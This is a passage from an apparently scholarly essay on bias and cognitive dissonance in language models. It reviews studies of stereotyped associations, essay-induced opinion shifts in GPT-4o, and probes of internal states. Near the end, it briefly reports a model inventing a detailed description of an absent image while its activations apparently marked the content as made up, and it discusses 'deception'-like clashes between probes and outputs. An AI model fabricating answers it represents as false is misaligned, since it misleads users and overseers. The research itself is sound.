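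Kelly's *Bias* (2022) defends the rival theory that an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as believing what the evidence supports. This theory does not require awareness either. It also helps to explain why people overlook their own biases, because someone who checks their judgements against the norms they already accept will usually find that they comply, as Ms. O would. MatGPT cannot check its own judgements, but if it regularly marks down women who are as qualified as the men it accepts, it departs from the norm of treating equally qualified applicants alike.

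Each theory seems to count too much as bias. Johnson's includes the visual system's helpful assumption that light comes from above, so on that theory calling a model biased is not in itself a criticism. The reviewer of Kelly's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who always gets one kind of foul the wrong way round, equally often for both teams. Kelly's theory counts this as bias because the referee departs systematically from the rules, but the referee seems incompetent rather than biased.

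A biased result does not prove that the process behind it was biased. A reviewer in Public Discourse (2023) imagines asking ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of the reviewer's own philosophical work and getting one that exaggerates its importance.

### Whether the fault lies in the data

In June 2020 a picture circulated online showing that a tool for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into one of a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He wrote that if developers trained the same tool on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African.

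Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, replies that LeCun's view conflates where in a system the bias is with who is responsible for it. Stinson also describes a case that better data would not have fixed. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, but could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer than others for lessons. The list of names was accurate. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration desk, but it was unfair here because the boards used it to distribute something scarce.

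In a system that learns, the rule and the data are harder to separate. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, describes a simple program that predicts whether people are good with computers. It stores the ages of people whose ability is already known, and gives each new person the most common classification among the five people closest in age. If four of those five are bad with computers, the program classifies a 75-year-old as bad with computers too. It contains no rule about old people but behaves as if it did. Johnson calls such a bias "truly implicit" and suggests that some human biases work the same way. Removing people's ages from the program might not help, because it could instead use something that correlates with age, such as how much a person trusts Fox News.

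Once a language model is trained, its developer could delete all the training text and the model would give the same answers, because the tendency is now in the weights. The text explains how the model became biased, but the bias can still be the model's own, just as we consider Ms. O's associations hers even though she presumably got them from other people.

Antony can accept part of the objection, because in her view a learner can be biased even when the fault is in the world it learns from. She thinks good and bad biases can come from the same mental habits, and that a bias does harm when it operates in the wrong environment. For example, she thinks most women probably do value family over career, but only because society forces women and not men to choose. Someone who learns this pattern and uses it to explain why there are few women scientists makes an injustice look like a fact of nature.

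Kelly's theory gives the objection more support, if one accepts an amendment from the *Notre Dame* reviewer, who argues that following misleading evidence is not bias. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were wrong, but their beliefs fitted what they could see. A model that faithfully reproduced the patterns in its text might likewise be mistaken without being biased. Kelly would disagree, because he counts accuracy as a norm. The amendment would not excuse a model whose answers are more skewed than its evidence, or one that relies on Mary's sex when it has her grades.

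### Associations that survive post-training

Researchers found human-like biases in language software several years before ChatGPT appeared. Johnson recounts a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text, women's names were more closely associated with family than with careers, men's names with science more than with the arts, and typically African-American names with unpleasant words. These results matched those of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and tend to be faster when the pairings fit a stereotype.

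Unlike those embeddings, chatbots undergo post-training to discourage stereotypes, and many pass direct tests of bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotyped guess but did not contain enough information to answer. In 98 per cent of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information.

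They then adapted the Implicit Association Test by giving models a shuffled list of words and asking them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score for a response is

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype) − 1

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a completely stereotyped one. In a typical response about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" after five sciences and two humanities subjects. That gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. When it had to write "black" or "white" after pleasant and unpleasant words, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

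A sceptic could reply that answering "pepper" to "salt" shows knowledge of a common phrase rather than an attitude to either. The task gives a model little to go on except association, and "black" and "white" have many uses unrelated to race. Psychologists have a similar dispute about the human test. The view that it measures regularities people have absorbed from their surroundings, rather than hidden prejudice, has gained ground over the past decade.

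Bai and colleagues' second test is harder to explain away. A model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided, for instance, which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. The bias was weaker than in the word test, and models refused about a fifth of these requests, but the decisions still disadvantaged the stereotyped groups on average. GPT-4 was also more likely to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for clerical jobs and those with typically white names for senior ones. On Johnson's theory, a model can be biased without endorsing the stereotype, as long as the association affects its decisions. Bai and colleagues draw no conclusions about the mechanism.

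### Answering directly and playing a part

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, compared what models say about groups with what they do when they play members of those groups. In the direct test, the researchers described a person's decision to GPT-4o, such as evacuating before a possible flood, and asked it to choose the person's most likely gender from a list that included "unknown". In the other test, GPT-4o created 100 personas for each gender, race or political position and then made a decision as each one. The researchers measured disparity as the highest rate of a decision in any group minus the lowest. When officials advised people not to join a protest, 99 of the 100 Asian personas stayed away and none of the Black personas did, a disparity of 0.99.

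Across twelve combinations of scenario and type of group, GPT-4o's average disparity was 0.083 when it answered directly and 0.549 when it acted. The low figure seems to come from a single combination. Asked about the political views of someone in the protest scenario, GPT-4o chose "liberal" all 500 times, which gives a disparity of 1. One twelfth is 0.083, so the other eleven must have been at or very near zero. A model that always answers "unknown" scores zero because the measure excludes those answers. The characters had to choose one of two actions, so part of the gap between the averages may reflect the chance to abstain rather than a difference between what the model says and what it does.

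Much of the disparity by gender and race in the flood scenario was apparently already in the characters' descriptions. Li and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to include in each description how likely the person would be to evacuate. When they left out this instruction, the differences disappeared.

The bias appears only across hundreds of characters, so it has to belong to the model that wrote them all. No single character is biased. An Asian woman who decides to avoid a protest, for example, has done nothing unfair to anyone. The role-play account of chatbots, which attributes a prejudice to the character rather than the model, therefore does not work here.

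It is less clear how far the disparities go beyond the evidence, since real groups do differ. Li and colleagues identified six differences that earlier research supports well, such as women evacuating more often than men, and GPT-4o's characters matched the direction of all six. They could not compare the sizes of the differences, but a split of 99 to 0 is hard to believe of any real population. The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. Characters defined by gender evacuated 73 per cent of the time on average, and characters defined by politics only 39 per cent, although real people have both a gender and political views.

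Older models showed the reverse pattern. GPT-3 had an average disparity of 0.808 when it answered directly and 0.069 when it acted. But most of its characters made the same choice whatever their description, so the second figure is probably low because the weaker model ignored the details, not because it was fairer.

### What written-out reasoning reduces

Written-out reasoning can weaken a model's stereotyped associations. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with and without this reasoning on fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. The average scores were:

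| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most informative, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

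They then tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. Some words are neutral in themselves but usually appear with positive or negative ones, such as "restore" in "restore peace" and "cause" in "cause damage". The models rated such words as neutral when asked directly, but on the word test they tended to pair "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency in any of the models.

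Reasoning seems to have reduced only the associations that developers train models to avoid. It had its largest effect on the link between race and guilt, which people widely recognise as a harmful stereotype, and almost none on words for skin tone such as "dark" and "light", which have many innocent uses. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values from post-training early on, or may suppress a stereotyped answer the model would otherwise give. If the second is right, the model resembles a person who corrects a prejudiced first thought, and the bias could still affect answers it gives without reasoning. They also warn that a lower score on this test does not necessarily mean less bias elsewhere.

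### Bias in the activations

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for occupational bias inside three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They collected sentences that an expert might write, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences that a beginner might write. Subtracting the average activations for the second set from the average for the first gave a direction e. For any later prompt with activations h, they calculated an expertise score:

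E = h · e / ‖e‖

A higher score means that the activations point further in the "expert" direction. To check that this direction affects behaviour, the researchers steered the models with it. Pushing towards "expert" made the models' answers to professional questions harder to read, as might be expected in writing for a specialist. Steering also changed decisions about 111 CVs for a job in information technology. Gemma-2-2B normally recommended hiring 49.6 per cent of the candidates, but this rose to 74.6 per cent when pushed towards "expert" and fell to 24.8 per cent when pushed the other way.

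Fuentes and Mueller then added phrases such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income" to the professional questions. Income affected both the expertise score and the reading level of the answers. They also report that the expertise score varied with race and gender while the reading level hardly changed, which would be a bias that ordinary tests miss. But the evidence for this is weak, because according to a caption in the same paper, the differences by race and gender were not significant. When they changed the names on the CVs to suggest a different race or gender, the expertise scores differed between groups but the hiring rates did not significantly.

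Some differences in the score may also not be biases. Fuentes and Mueller treat income as irrelevant to expertise once a person's profession and education are known, but the simplest prompts included neither, and a high income is some evidence of professional training. Stating a relevant profession usually reduced the differences between groups in two of the models, as expected if they had been using group membership to fill in missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, it often increased the differences, which is harder to justify.

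A difference that exists only in the activations resembles Ms. O's bias before she joins an admissions committee. It has not yet harmed anyone, but the steering results show that moving the activations along the same direction can change decisions. On Johnson's theory, the difference counts as a bias about hiring only if it would affect hiring in some realistic situation, and these experiments have not found such a situation.

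### Which stage of training is responsible

A bias in the weights could come from pretraining, from the examples developers use in post-training, or from chance, since two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates these causes for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning and decision-making. The researchers scored each model on each bias and examined which models had similar scores. Similar models should share post-training examples if post-training were the main cause, or the same pretrained model if pretraining were. They concluded that pretraining was the main cause and that chance made a small difference.

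This supports the claim that biases come from the data, but developers also make choices in pretraining. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites research on C4, a large collection of web text. C4's creators tried to filter out harmful material, but the filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. A model trained on C4 would learn the skew the filter added as well as the skew already in web text.

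Some biases probably come from post-training. The models that Bai and colleagues tested tended to favour gay candidates. This preference is unlikely to come from web text, because it reverses the stereotypes found there. Fuentes and Mueller also cite evidence that training a model to behave well can push its biases in the anti-stereotypical direction.

### Text with no neutral standard

Murray-Rust and colleagues think that "bias" is often the wrong word for what language models do, because a bias is always relative to some standard. In hiring or lending, a law or a principle of equal treatment can supply that standard. When a model writes a story or discusses a political idea, there may be no decision to check and no correct version to compare the text with. If someone asks for a hundred stories about surgeons, half the surgeons could be women, or the share of women could match that in real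 hospitals or in existing novels, and each choice expresses a view about what stories should do.

Even for decisions, a program can be unbiased by one reasonable standard and biased by another. Johnson describes a mathematical result about predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which shows that when groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect predictor can avoid such conflicts altogether. Suppose a program labels people "high risk" or "low risk", and in every group 80 per cent of those labelled high risk and 20 per cent of those labelled low risk go on to reoffend. It labels 50 of the 100 people in group A high risk, and 20 of the 100 in group B. In group A, 50 people will not reoffend, and 10 of them (20 per cent) are labelled high risk. In group B, 68 people will not reoffend, and 4 of them (6 per cent) are labelled high risk. The labels are equally reliable for both groups,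 but a person who will not reoffend is more than three times as likely to be labelled high risk in group A as in group B.

Researchers can still test open-ended text for bias in some ways, such as by asking for the same reference letter for Julia and for Ben and comparing the two. If Ben's letters regularly praise his brilliance and Julia's her helpfulness, the model has treated similar cases differently, even though there is no single correct letter. The argument is stronger for choices of topic, tone and political outlook, where there is often no such pair to compare. In those cases, any consistent tendency in the model's open-ended writing is a bias on Johnson's theory, though not necessarily a bad one, whereas on Kelly's there is no objectionable bias unless the model departs from a genuine norm.

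Murray-Rust and colleagues propose asking instead what position a model's text expresses and who put it there. They trace that position through several layers, including the training text, post-training, the developer's hidden instructions, the application and the conversation. One study they cite found that the framing of the questions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. A political slant comes from the hidden instructions if it disappears when the developer rewrites them, and is in the model's weights if it survives such changes, regardless of which text it was first learned from.

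## Whether a model changes its opinions to fit what it has written

A chatbot's earlier replies stay in its context window, so they might change the opinions it expresses later, as a developer's hidden instructions can. If a chatbot wrote an essay praising a politician and then rated the politician more highly than it otherwise would, its change would resemble that of the students who argued for higher tuition fees. But the chatbot's change would have several possible explanations. Praise in the context window may make further praise more likely, whoever wrote it. The chatbot may also infer an opinion from having written the essay, as Bem thought people do. Dissonance would explain the change only if it came from a conflict between the essay and something the chatbot already thought.

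### Essays for and against Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay of about 600 words in each of 150 separate conversations, held in October 2024 with ChatGPT's memory feature switched off. A third of the essays argued that Vladimir Putin was a good leader, a third argued that he was a bad one, and a third explained the normal distribution in statistics.

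The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated. They asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin and told it not to base them on the essay. It rated him from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. Each question had its own branch of the conversation, so one rating could not influence another.

Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings and rescaled them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all conversations. The average was +1.04 after praise, 0.00 after the statistics essay and −1.03 after criticism. An earlier pilot study gives an idea of the size of these differences in ordinary points. When the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write the essays, it rated Putin's leadership 5.2 after praise, 4.0 after statistics and 2.9 after criticism.

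Lehr and colleagues stress that these effects are larger than those in human experiments. They measure the effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Compared with the statistics essay, praise gave a d of 2.16 and criticism gave 1.80. But repeated runs of one model vary less than different people do, which makes d larger for the same change in rating. In the pilot, criticism lowered the leadership rating by 1.1 points, and d was 2.2 because the standard deviation was only about half a point. Among the students in the 39-laboratory replication, the standard deviation was about 1.9 on a nine-point scale, so a 1.1-point change would give a d of about 0.6.

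### The effect of being offered a choice

The first study could not rule out that the essay's tone simply carried over into the ratings. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran 900 more conversations in which they varied how much choice the prompt offered. Some prompts said that GPT-4o could "freely choose" which kind of essay to write, but that the researchers already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. The remaining prompts ordered it to write a particular kind. The average ratings, again rescaled, were:

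| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between "for" and "against" | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The choice effect is the difference between the two gaps, 2.32 − 1.76 = 0.56, well beyond chance. Compared with the statistics essay in the same column, choice added about as much to the effect of praise (0.29) as to the effect of criticism (0.27). Its effect on praise looks larger in the unadjusted ratings because choice also slightly raised the ratings after the statistics essay. The gap without choice was about three quarters as large as the gap with choice.

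Lehr and colleagues had expected choice to make no difference, because they assumed that a machine has no sense of whether it is acting freely or under orders. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), Lehr accepts that praise in the context window would lead to more praise, but says this cannot explain why the effect grew when GPT-4o seemed to have a choice. Psychologists link the effect of choice on people to a sense of self, so Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like one, though they do not claim that it is conscious.

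They also considered whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice, and so given itself better arguments. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin. They originally planned to have it rate persuasiveness, but Claude consistently refused to call the pro-Putin essays persuasive, so it rated each essay's clarity, its positivity about Putin, how good a leader its author seemed to think he was, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who already agreed. The ratings differed slightly between essays written with and without a choice. For example, the pro-Putin essays scored 6.41 for positivity with a choice and 6.28 without, on a seven-point scale. When the researchers adjusted for all four ratings, the choice effect fell only from 0.56 to 0.53.

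This makes essay quality an unlikely explanation, but four ratings cannot capture everything about a 600-word essay. Claude gave nearly every essay close to full marks for clarity, so that rating was of little use for comparing them. A stronger control would place the same essay after both kinds of prompt.

### Why a context effect might depend on choice

Lehr and colleagues' argument depends on a context effect being the same with or without a choice. But the words "freely choose" are also in the context window, and a model can respond to them like any other text. People who volunteer to praise a politician are more likely to admire that politician than people ordered to do so. A model that has learned this from human writing would give higher ratings after voluntary praise, without any drive to be consistent. On the role-play account, GPT-4o would be continuing to play someone who had chosen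 to praise Putin.

The prompts also differed in ways other than choice. The order to write praise ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin" and specified a favourable essay three times. The prompt that offered a choice had no such demand, mentioned both sides, and gave the researchers' reason for needing one kind more than the other. Any of these differences could have affected the ratings. Running more conversations makes the estimate for these prompts more precise, but it cannot show which difference mattered or whether other wordings would have the same effect.

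The pilot studies used slightly different prompts, and their results were less consistent. In the first, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 2.1 after criticism it had chosen to write and 2.9 after criticism it had been told to write. After praise, choice made no clear difference (5.1 and 5.2). In the second pilot, on Putin's vision, choice again had a clear effect only after criticism. Lehr and colleagues report that most of their twelve pilots supported the main result, but that a few did not clearly do so, particularly those that varied choice more weakly.

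Dissonance requires an existing attitude for the essay to conflict with, but in the pilots GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at about 4, "neither good nor bad", after writing the statistics essay. Neither praise nor criticism clearly contradicts that rating. GPT-4o rated his vision higher, at 5.8, so criticism should have produced more conflict than praise, and criticism did change that rating more. This fits dissonance theory, but praise also had less room to raise the rating, which was already near the top of the scale.

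### Essays that the model did not write

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) tested whether it matters who wrote the essay by repeating Lehr and colleagues' first study three times. In each version, GPT-4o's essay was in the conversation in some runs, and the user's message supplied an essay in others. The first version used the ChatGPT website, and the second used the interface programs use to send text to a model. The third put the whole exchange into a single block of text, labelled as written by either the user or the model.

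In all three versions, the model's ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay, even when the user had supplied the essay. Cummins and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the text in its context window, not resolving a conflict with something it had done. This seriously weakens the case for dissonance based on the first study alone. It matters most on the self-model view, which requires a system to represent the essay as its own.

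However, a shift in both cases does not rule out an effect of authorship, which would show up as a larger shift when the model is the author. People can also change their minds after reading someone else's essay, but that does not show that writing one affects them in the same way. Cummins and colleagues argue that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, since both enter the same context window. But the window also contains labels that mark who wrote each message, so a model could treat the two differently.

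The experiments also don't test whether choice adds anything, because all three versions repeat the first study, in which the researchers offered GPT-4o a choice every time. Cummins and colleagues argue more generally that small changes to a prompt often have large and surprising effects on a model's output, and they see no evidence that the word "choose" is a special case. Lehr and colleagues can answer that the effect went in the direction that dissonance theory predicts, for both praise and criticism. This is some evidence for the choice effect, but an arbitrary effect of wording would also widen the gap, rather than narrow it, about half the time.

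Cummins and colleagues also object to treating "context effect" as a rival explanation. Everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context window, so any dissonance it had would work through that window. This undermines both Lehr and colleagues' attempt to establish a sense of self by ruling out context effects and the inference that an effect cannot be cognitive because it depends on context.

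In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human. They had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and had said this was not evidence of sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. Part of the disagreement is about what to call the behaviour. The preprint of their original paper had "cognitive consistency" in its title, a broader term that also covers Bem's theory, but the journal version used "cognitive dissonance". Their experiments do not favour dissonance over Bem's theory, since both can explain why a freely chosen act would change an opinion more than an imposed one.

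### A match with the textbook

Among the students in the 39 laboratories, choice did not have the effect that Lehr and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Arguing for the unpopular policy had an effect of d = 0.26 compared with writing a neutral essay. The effect of choice was d = −0.03, and Vaidis and colleagues could rule out an effect much above 0.04 in the predicted direction. The students had noticed the difference in choice. The group reminded of its freedom to refuse rated that freedom at 6.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the instructed group.

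GPT-4o therefore behaves more like the people described in textbooks than like these students, possibly because it learned the textbook account. Psychologists have written for decades that people change their attitudes more after acting freely, and GPT-4o's training text presumably included much of this work. The prompts it received also closely followed the wording of human dissonance experiments. The choice effect surprised Lehr and colleagues partly because they doubted that dissonance is embedded in language the way prejudice is. But a model could learn the effect from descriptions of it, even if people never showed it in their ordinary behaviour.

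Researchers still disagree about the human evidence, however. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the replication using how free the students said they had felt instead of which instructions they had received. Among those who had argued against their own view, only students who reported high freedom moved towards the essay's position, which fits the original theory. Sleegers and colleagues reply that students with strong opinions may have felt less free and been harder to persuade, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. They add that among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer changed less, which the theory does not explain.

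The older experiments are too small to settle the question. A study would need 86 people in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the 104 earlier studies that Sleegers and colleagues list had that many, and none had a plan registered in advance.

If a future experiment found a choice effect in people, perhaps by giving them firmer orders, GPT-4o's behaviour would match theirs. The match would still be weak evidence of a shared cause, because a model would behave the same way if it had learned either the textbook account or the ordinary connection between free choice and sincerity. The basic shift in opinion after writing an essay is a better match, since it appeared in both GPT-4o and the students. But it is also the part of the result that Cummins and colleagues reproduced with essays the model had not written.

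### Simulated participants who follow a theory

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and two universities, used the language model Gemma 2 to play participants in simulated versions of classic experiments. Each participant had a personality and invented memories, and a program kept track of what happened to them. Some participants were played by the model alone, while for others the model first had to answer a series of questions based on a psychological theory.

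The procedure based on Festinger's theory has these steps:

1. Summarise what the participant has been doing.
2. List three of the participant's attitudes and three of their beliefs that bear on the situation.
3. Look for contradictions and judge whether any is important.
4. If one is, record that the participant feels discomfort and propose three ways to resolve it.
5. Choose the most plausible way and add it to the participant's memory as a thought.

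In Matyas and colleagues' example, a participant called Priya finds a task boring but agrees, for five dollars, to tell someone else it was enjoyable. The model identifies the contradiction and lists three thoughts Priya might have: that five dollars is fair, that helping the experimenter matters more than money, or that she should exaggerate her enjoyment. It selects the first.

A procedure based on the psychologist Elliot Aronson's version of cognitive dissonance theory reacts only to contradictions that threaten a person's view of themselves as moral or competent. Another, based on Bem's theory, involves identifying what kind of person the participant is and what kind of situation they are in, then working out what such a person would do, without checking for contradictions.

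In one experiment, participants rated three products on an eight-point scale, chose one of two to take home, and then rated the products again. The choice was hard when they had given the two products similar ratings and easy when the ratings were far apart. Dissonance theory predicts that people will raise their opinion of the chosen product more after a hard choice. The average changes were:

| Participants | Hard choice | Easy choice |
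|---|---|---|
| People in the original study | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Model with Festinger's steps | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Model with Aronson's steps | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| Model with Bem's steps | 1.45 | −0.50 |
| Model alone | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The model alone barely changed its ratings, and Matyas and colleagues report that it showed no attitude change in their other experiments either. These included a version of Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task and an experiment in which participants waited to eat a dead earthworm, then learned they could measure it instead. The models that followed a theory reproduced the known result each time.

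The researchers adjusted the simulations until the known effects appeared, so this success is not independent evidence for the theories. In early versions, for example, every participant waited in a café before the experiment, which clashed with some participants' personalities and caused unintended dissonance. The researchers then had each participant wait somewhere suitable. Festinger's procedure also included a reminder that people usually justify what they have done rather than reverse it. Simulations of all three theories produced the main pattern, so a change of opinion in a model does not show which process caused it. Matyas and colleagues consider the adjustments useful because they reveal conditions that the original theories did not state.

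The simulations do show how a program could implement the functional role of dissonance. Like Abelson's ideology machine, the combination of Gemma 2 and Festinger's procedure compares attitudes with actions, registers a conflict and changes something as a result. A functionalist could count this as a simple form of dissonance, but it belongs to the whole program rather than to the language model alone. Someone who thinks dissonance must be felt would not be satisfied, because the "discomfort" is a sentence in the participant's record.

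The difference between the tasks may explain why GPT-4o shifted a lot and the plain model did not change. GPT-4o had just written 600 words on one side of a question, whereas choosing a coffee maker puts hardly any argument for it into the context window. If GPT-4o's shift came mainly from the content of its essay, a plain model should change little after choosing between products. The models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

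### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and the effect may be weaker in its successors. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* tested a related effect, whether the order of the evidence in a legal case changes judgements of guilt. People, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested were also less sensitive to how a choice was framed. Both results suggest that an essay might influence a newer model less, but neither study varied whether the model had chosen to write something.

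*AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) looked for dissonance in several models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, by giving them contradictory or changing prompts. It treated hedging, excessive justification and sudden changes of position as possible signs. These are weaker evidence than a change of opinion after writing an essay, because a model might be hedging in response to a contradiction in the user's messages rather than a conflict among its own attitudes.

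Reasoning before answering could make a model more or less likely to change its opinion to fit an essay it has written. The model might write that it had produced the essay on request and should ignore it, or it might find further support for what it had said. Researchers could measure this by switching reasoning on and off in the same model, as Apsel and Jones did for stereotypes.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

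Researchers can run an experiment on language models that would be very hard to run on people. They can insert the same essay after every version of the prompt and label it as the model's own work, so its quality does not vary. They could then vary the apparent author, whether the request offered a choice, and the model's prior opinion of the topic, which they would measure in separate conversations.

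The explanations predict different results. In the table, "carry-over" means that the essay's content and tone influence the ratings regardless of who wrote it or why.

| Condition | Carry-over | Self-perception | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay has another author | Same shift | Smaller shift | Smaller shift |
| The request offers a choice instead of giving an order | Same shift | Larger shift | Larger shift |
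| The model had no opinion on the topic | Shift | Shift | Little or no shift |
| The essay supports an opinion the model already held | Shift, if the scale leaves room | Shift, if the scale leaves room | No shift |

The first two conditions separate carry-over from the other explanations. The last two separate self-perception from dissonance, because someone with no opinion can infer one from their own essay but has no existing opinion for the essay to contradict. To test self-perception further, the researchers could give the conversation to a fresh copy of the model and ask what the writer probably thinks. If the first copy infers its opinion the way an outside reader would, its ratings should rise and fall with the fresh copy's guesses.

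The experiment would need many topics and many ways of offering a choice or giving an order. The two kinds of request should be equally long, polite and clear about which side the essay should take. Researchers should also check that the effect holds across wordings and topics, because repeating the same two prompts a thousand times would still compare only those two prompts.

Even the pattern in the last column could come from a model that had learned how participants in dissonance experiments are supposed to behave. Researchers could make this less likely by using situations that do not resemble a psychology experiment. For example, a coding assistant could choose a software library that it had previously rated poorly, and later review it for another user. But behaviour alone cannot rule out a good imitation. Researchers would also have to find an internal state that represents the conflict,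 and show that the model stops changing its opinion when they suppress that state.

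## Whether anything inside a model registers a conflict

A language model could contain two states that conflict, a signal that they conflict, and a negative feeling about the conflict. Festinger's account of dissonance requires all three, while a functionalist account can leave out the feeling.

### When a probe contradicts the output

A probe can sometimes find the right answer in a model's activations when the model's output is wrong. In one example, a model gave a high probability to "yes" as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe favoured "no". Some researchers compared such cases to deception, as if the model knew the truth and said something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this idea in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They described three patterns that could make a probe more accurate than the output:

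- Confabulation: the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier work and do not claim that the models intended anything.
- Heterogeneity: the output does better on some questions and the probe on others.

Only "deception" looks like a clash between two definite states. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-J's output and of the probe, and the result of combining them.

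| Questions | Output | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exam questions | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| True-or-false claims | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Confident contradictions were common only on the true-or-false claims, where the output did no better than chance and the probe also made many errors. On the other questions, most disagreements arose when the output or the probe was unsure. The researchers combined the two by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. If the probe gives the right answer 0.4 and the output gives it 0.9, equal weights produce 0.65, which is enough to choose that answer. Combining them improved results on science questions, which suggests that the output contained information the probe had missed, and that the probe was not simply detecting correct answers that the model withheld.

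The probe also had an advantage in the comparison, because only it had learned from labelled examples. After similar training, GPT2-XL's output beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the true-or-false claims, but trailed it by 1.7 on the yes-or-no questions.

These disagreements are even harder to treat as conflicts between beliefs after later work, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on negated sentences and Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" tests. The probe may have detected something other than beliefs.

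Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report on safety tests published with the model, gives a newer example. In one test, a message asked about an image, but the conversation contained only a placeholder. The model described the image in detail anyway. Researchers then used a second network to turn the model's activations into short pieces of text, which repeatedly described the model as making the content up. Anthropic warns that this network can also invent things. If the descriptions were right, the model represented its answer as false while writing it. That conflict is clearer than most of the disagreements in GPT-J, but it doesn't establish dissonance, because a person can also lie knowingly without feeling any discomfort.

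### When new text contradicts a model's view

A model's stored knowledge can also conflict with text in its context window. To test whether the activations register this conflict, researchers could train a probe to separate passages that contradict the model's usual answer from passages that support it. But many of the contradicting passages would be false, so the probe might detect odd content instead of a conflict. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted. For example, a recipe that says to bake a cake at 350 °F contradicts a model trained to say 450 °F, but agrees with the same model before that training. A signal of conflict should therefore appear only after the training.

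*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) measured uncertainty. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its view of each claim. The researchers showed the model its earlier rating and reasoning alongside this statement, which they attributed to a source and a study. The sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the studies from a pilot with 24 people to a large randomised trial. The models mostly kept their views of clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. They changed their views more on claims that exaggerated something reasonable.

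For two of the models, Qi and Lerman could also read the probabilities p₁ to p₇ of the seven possible ratings. They measured how spread out these were:

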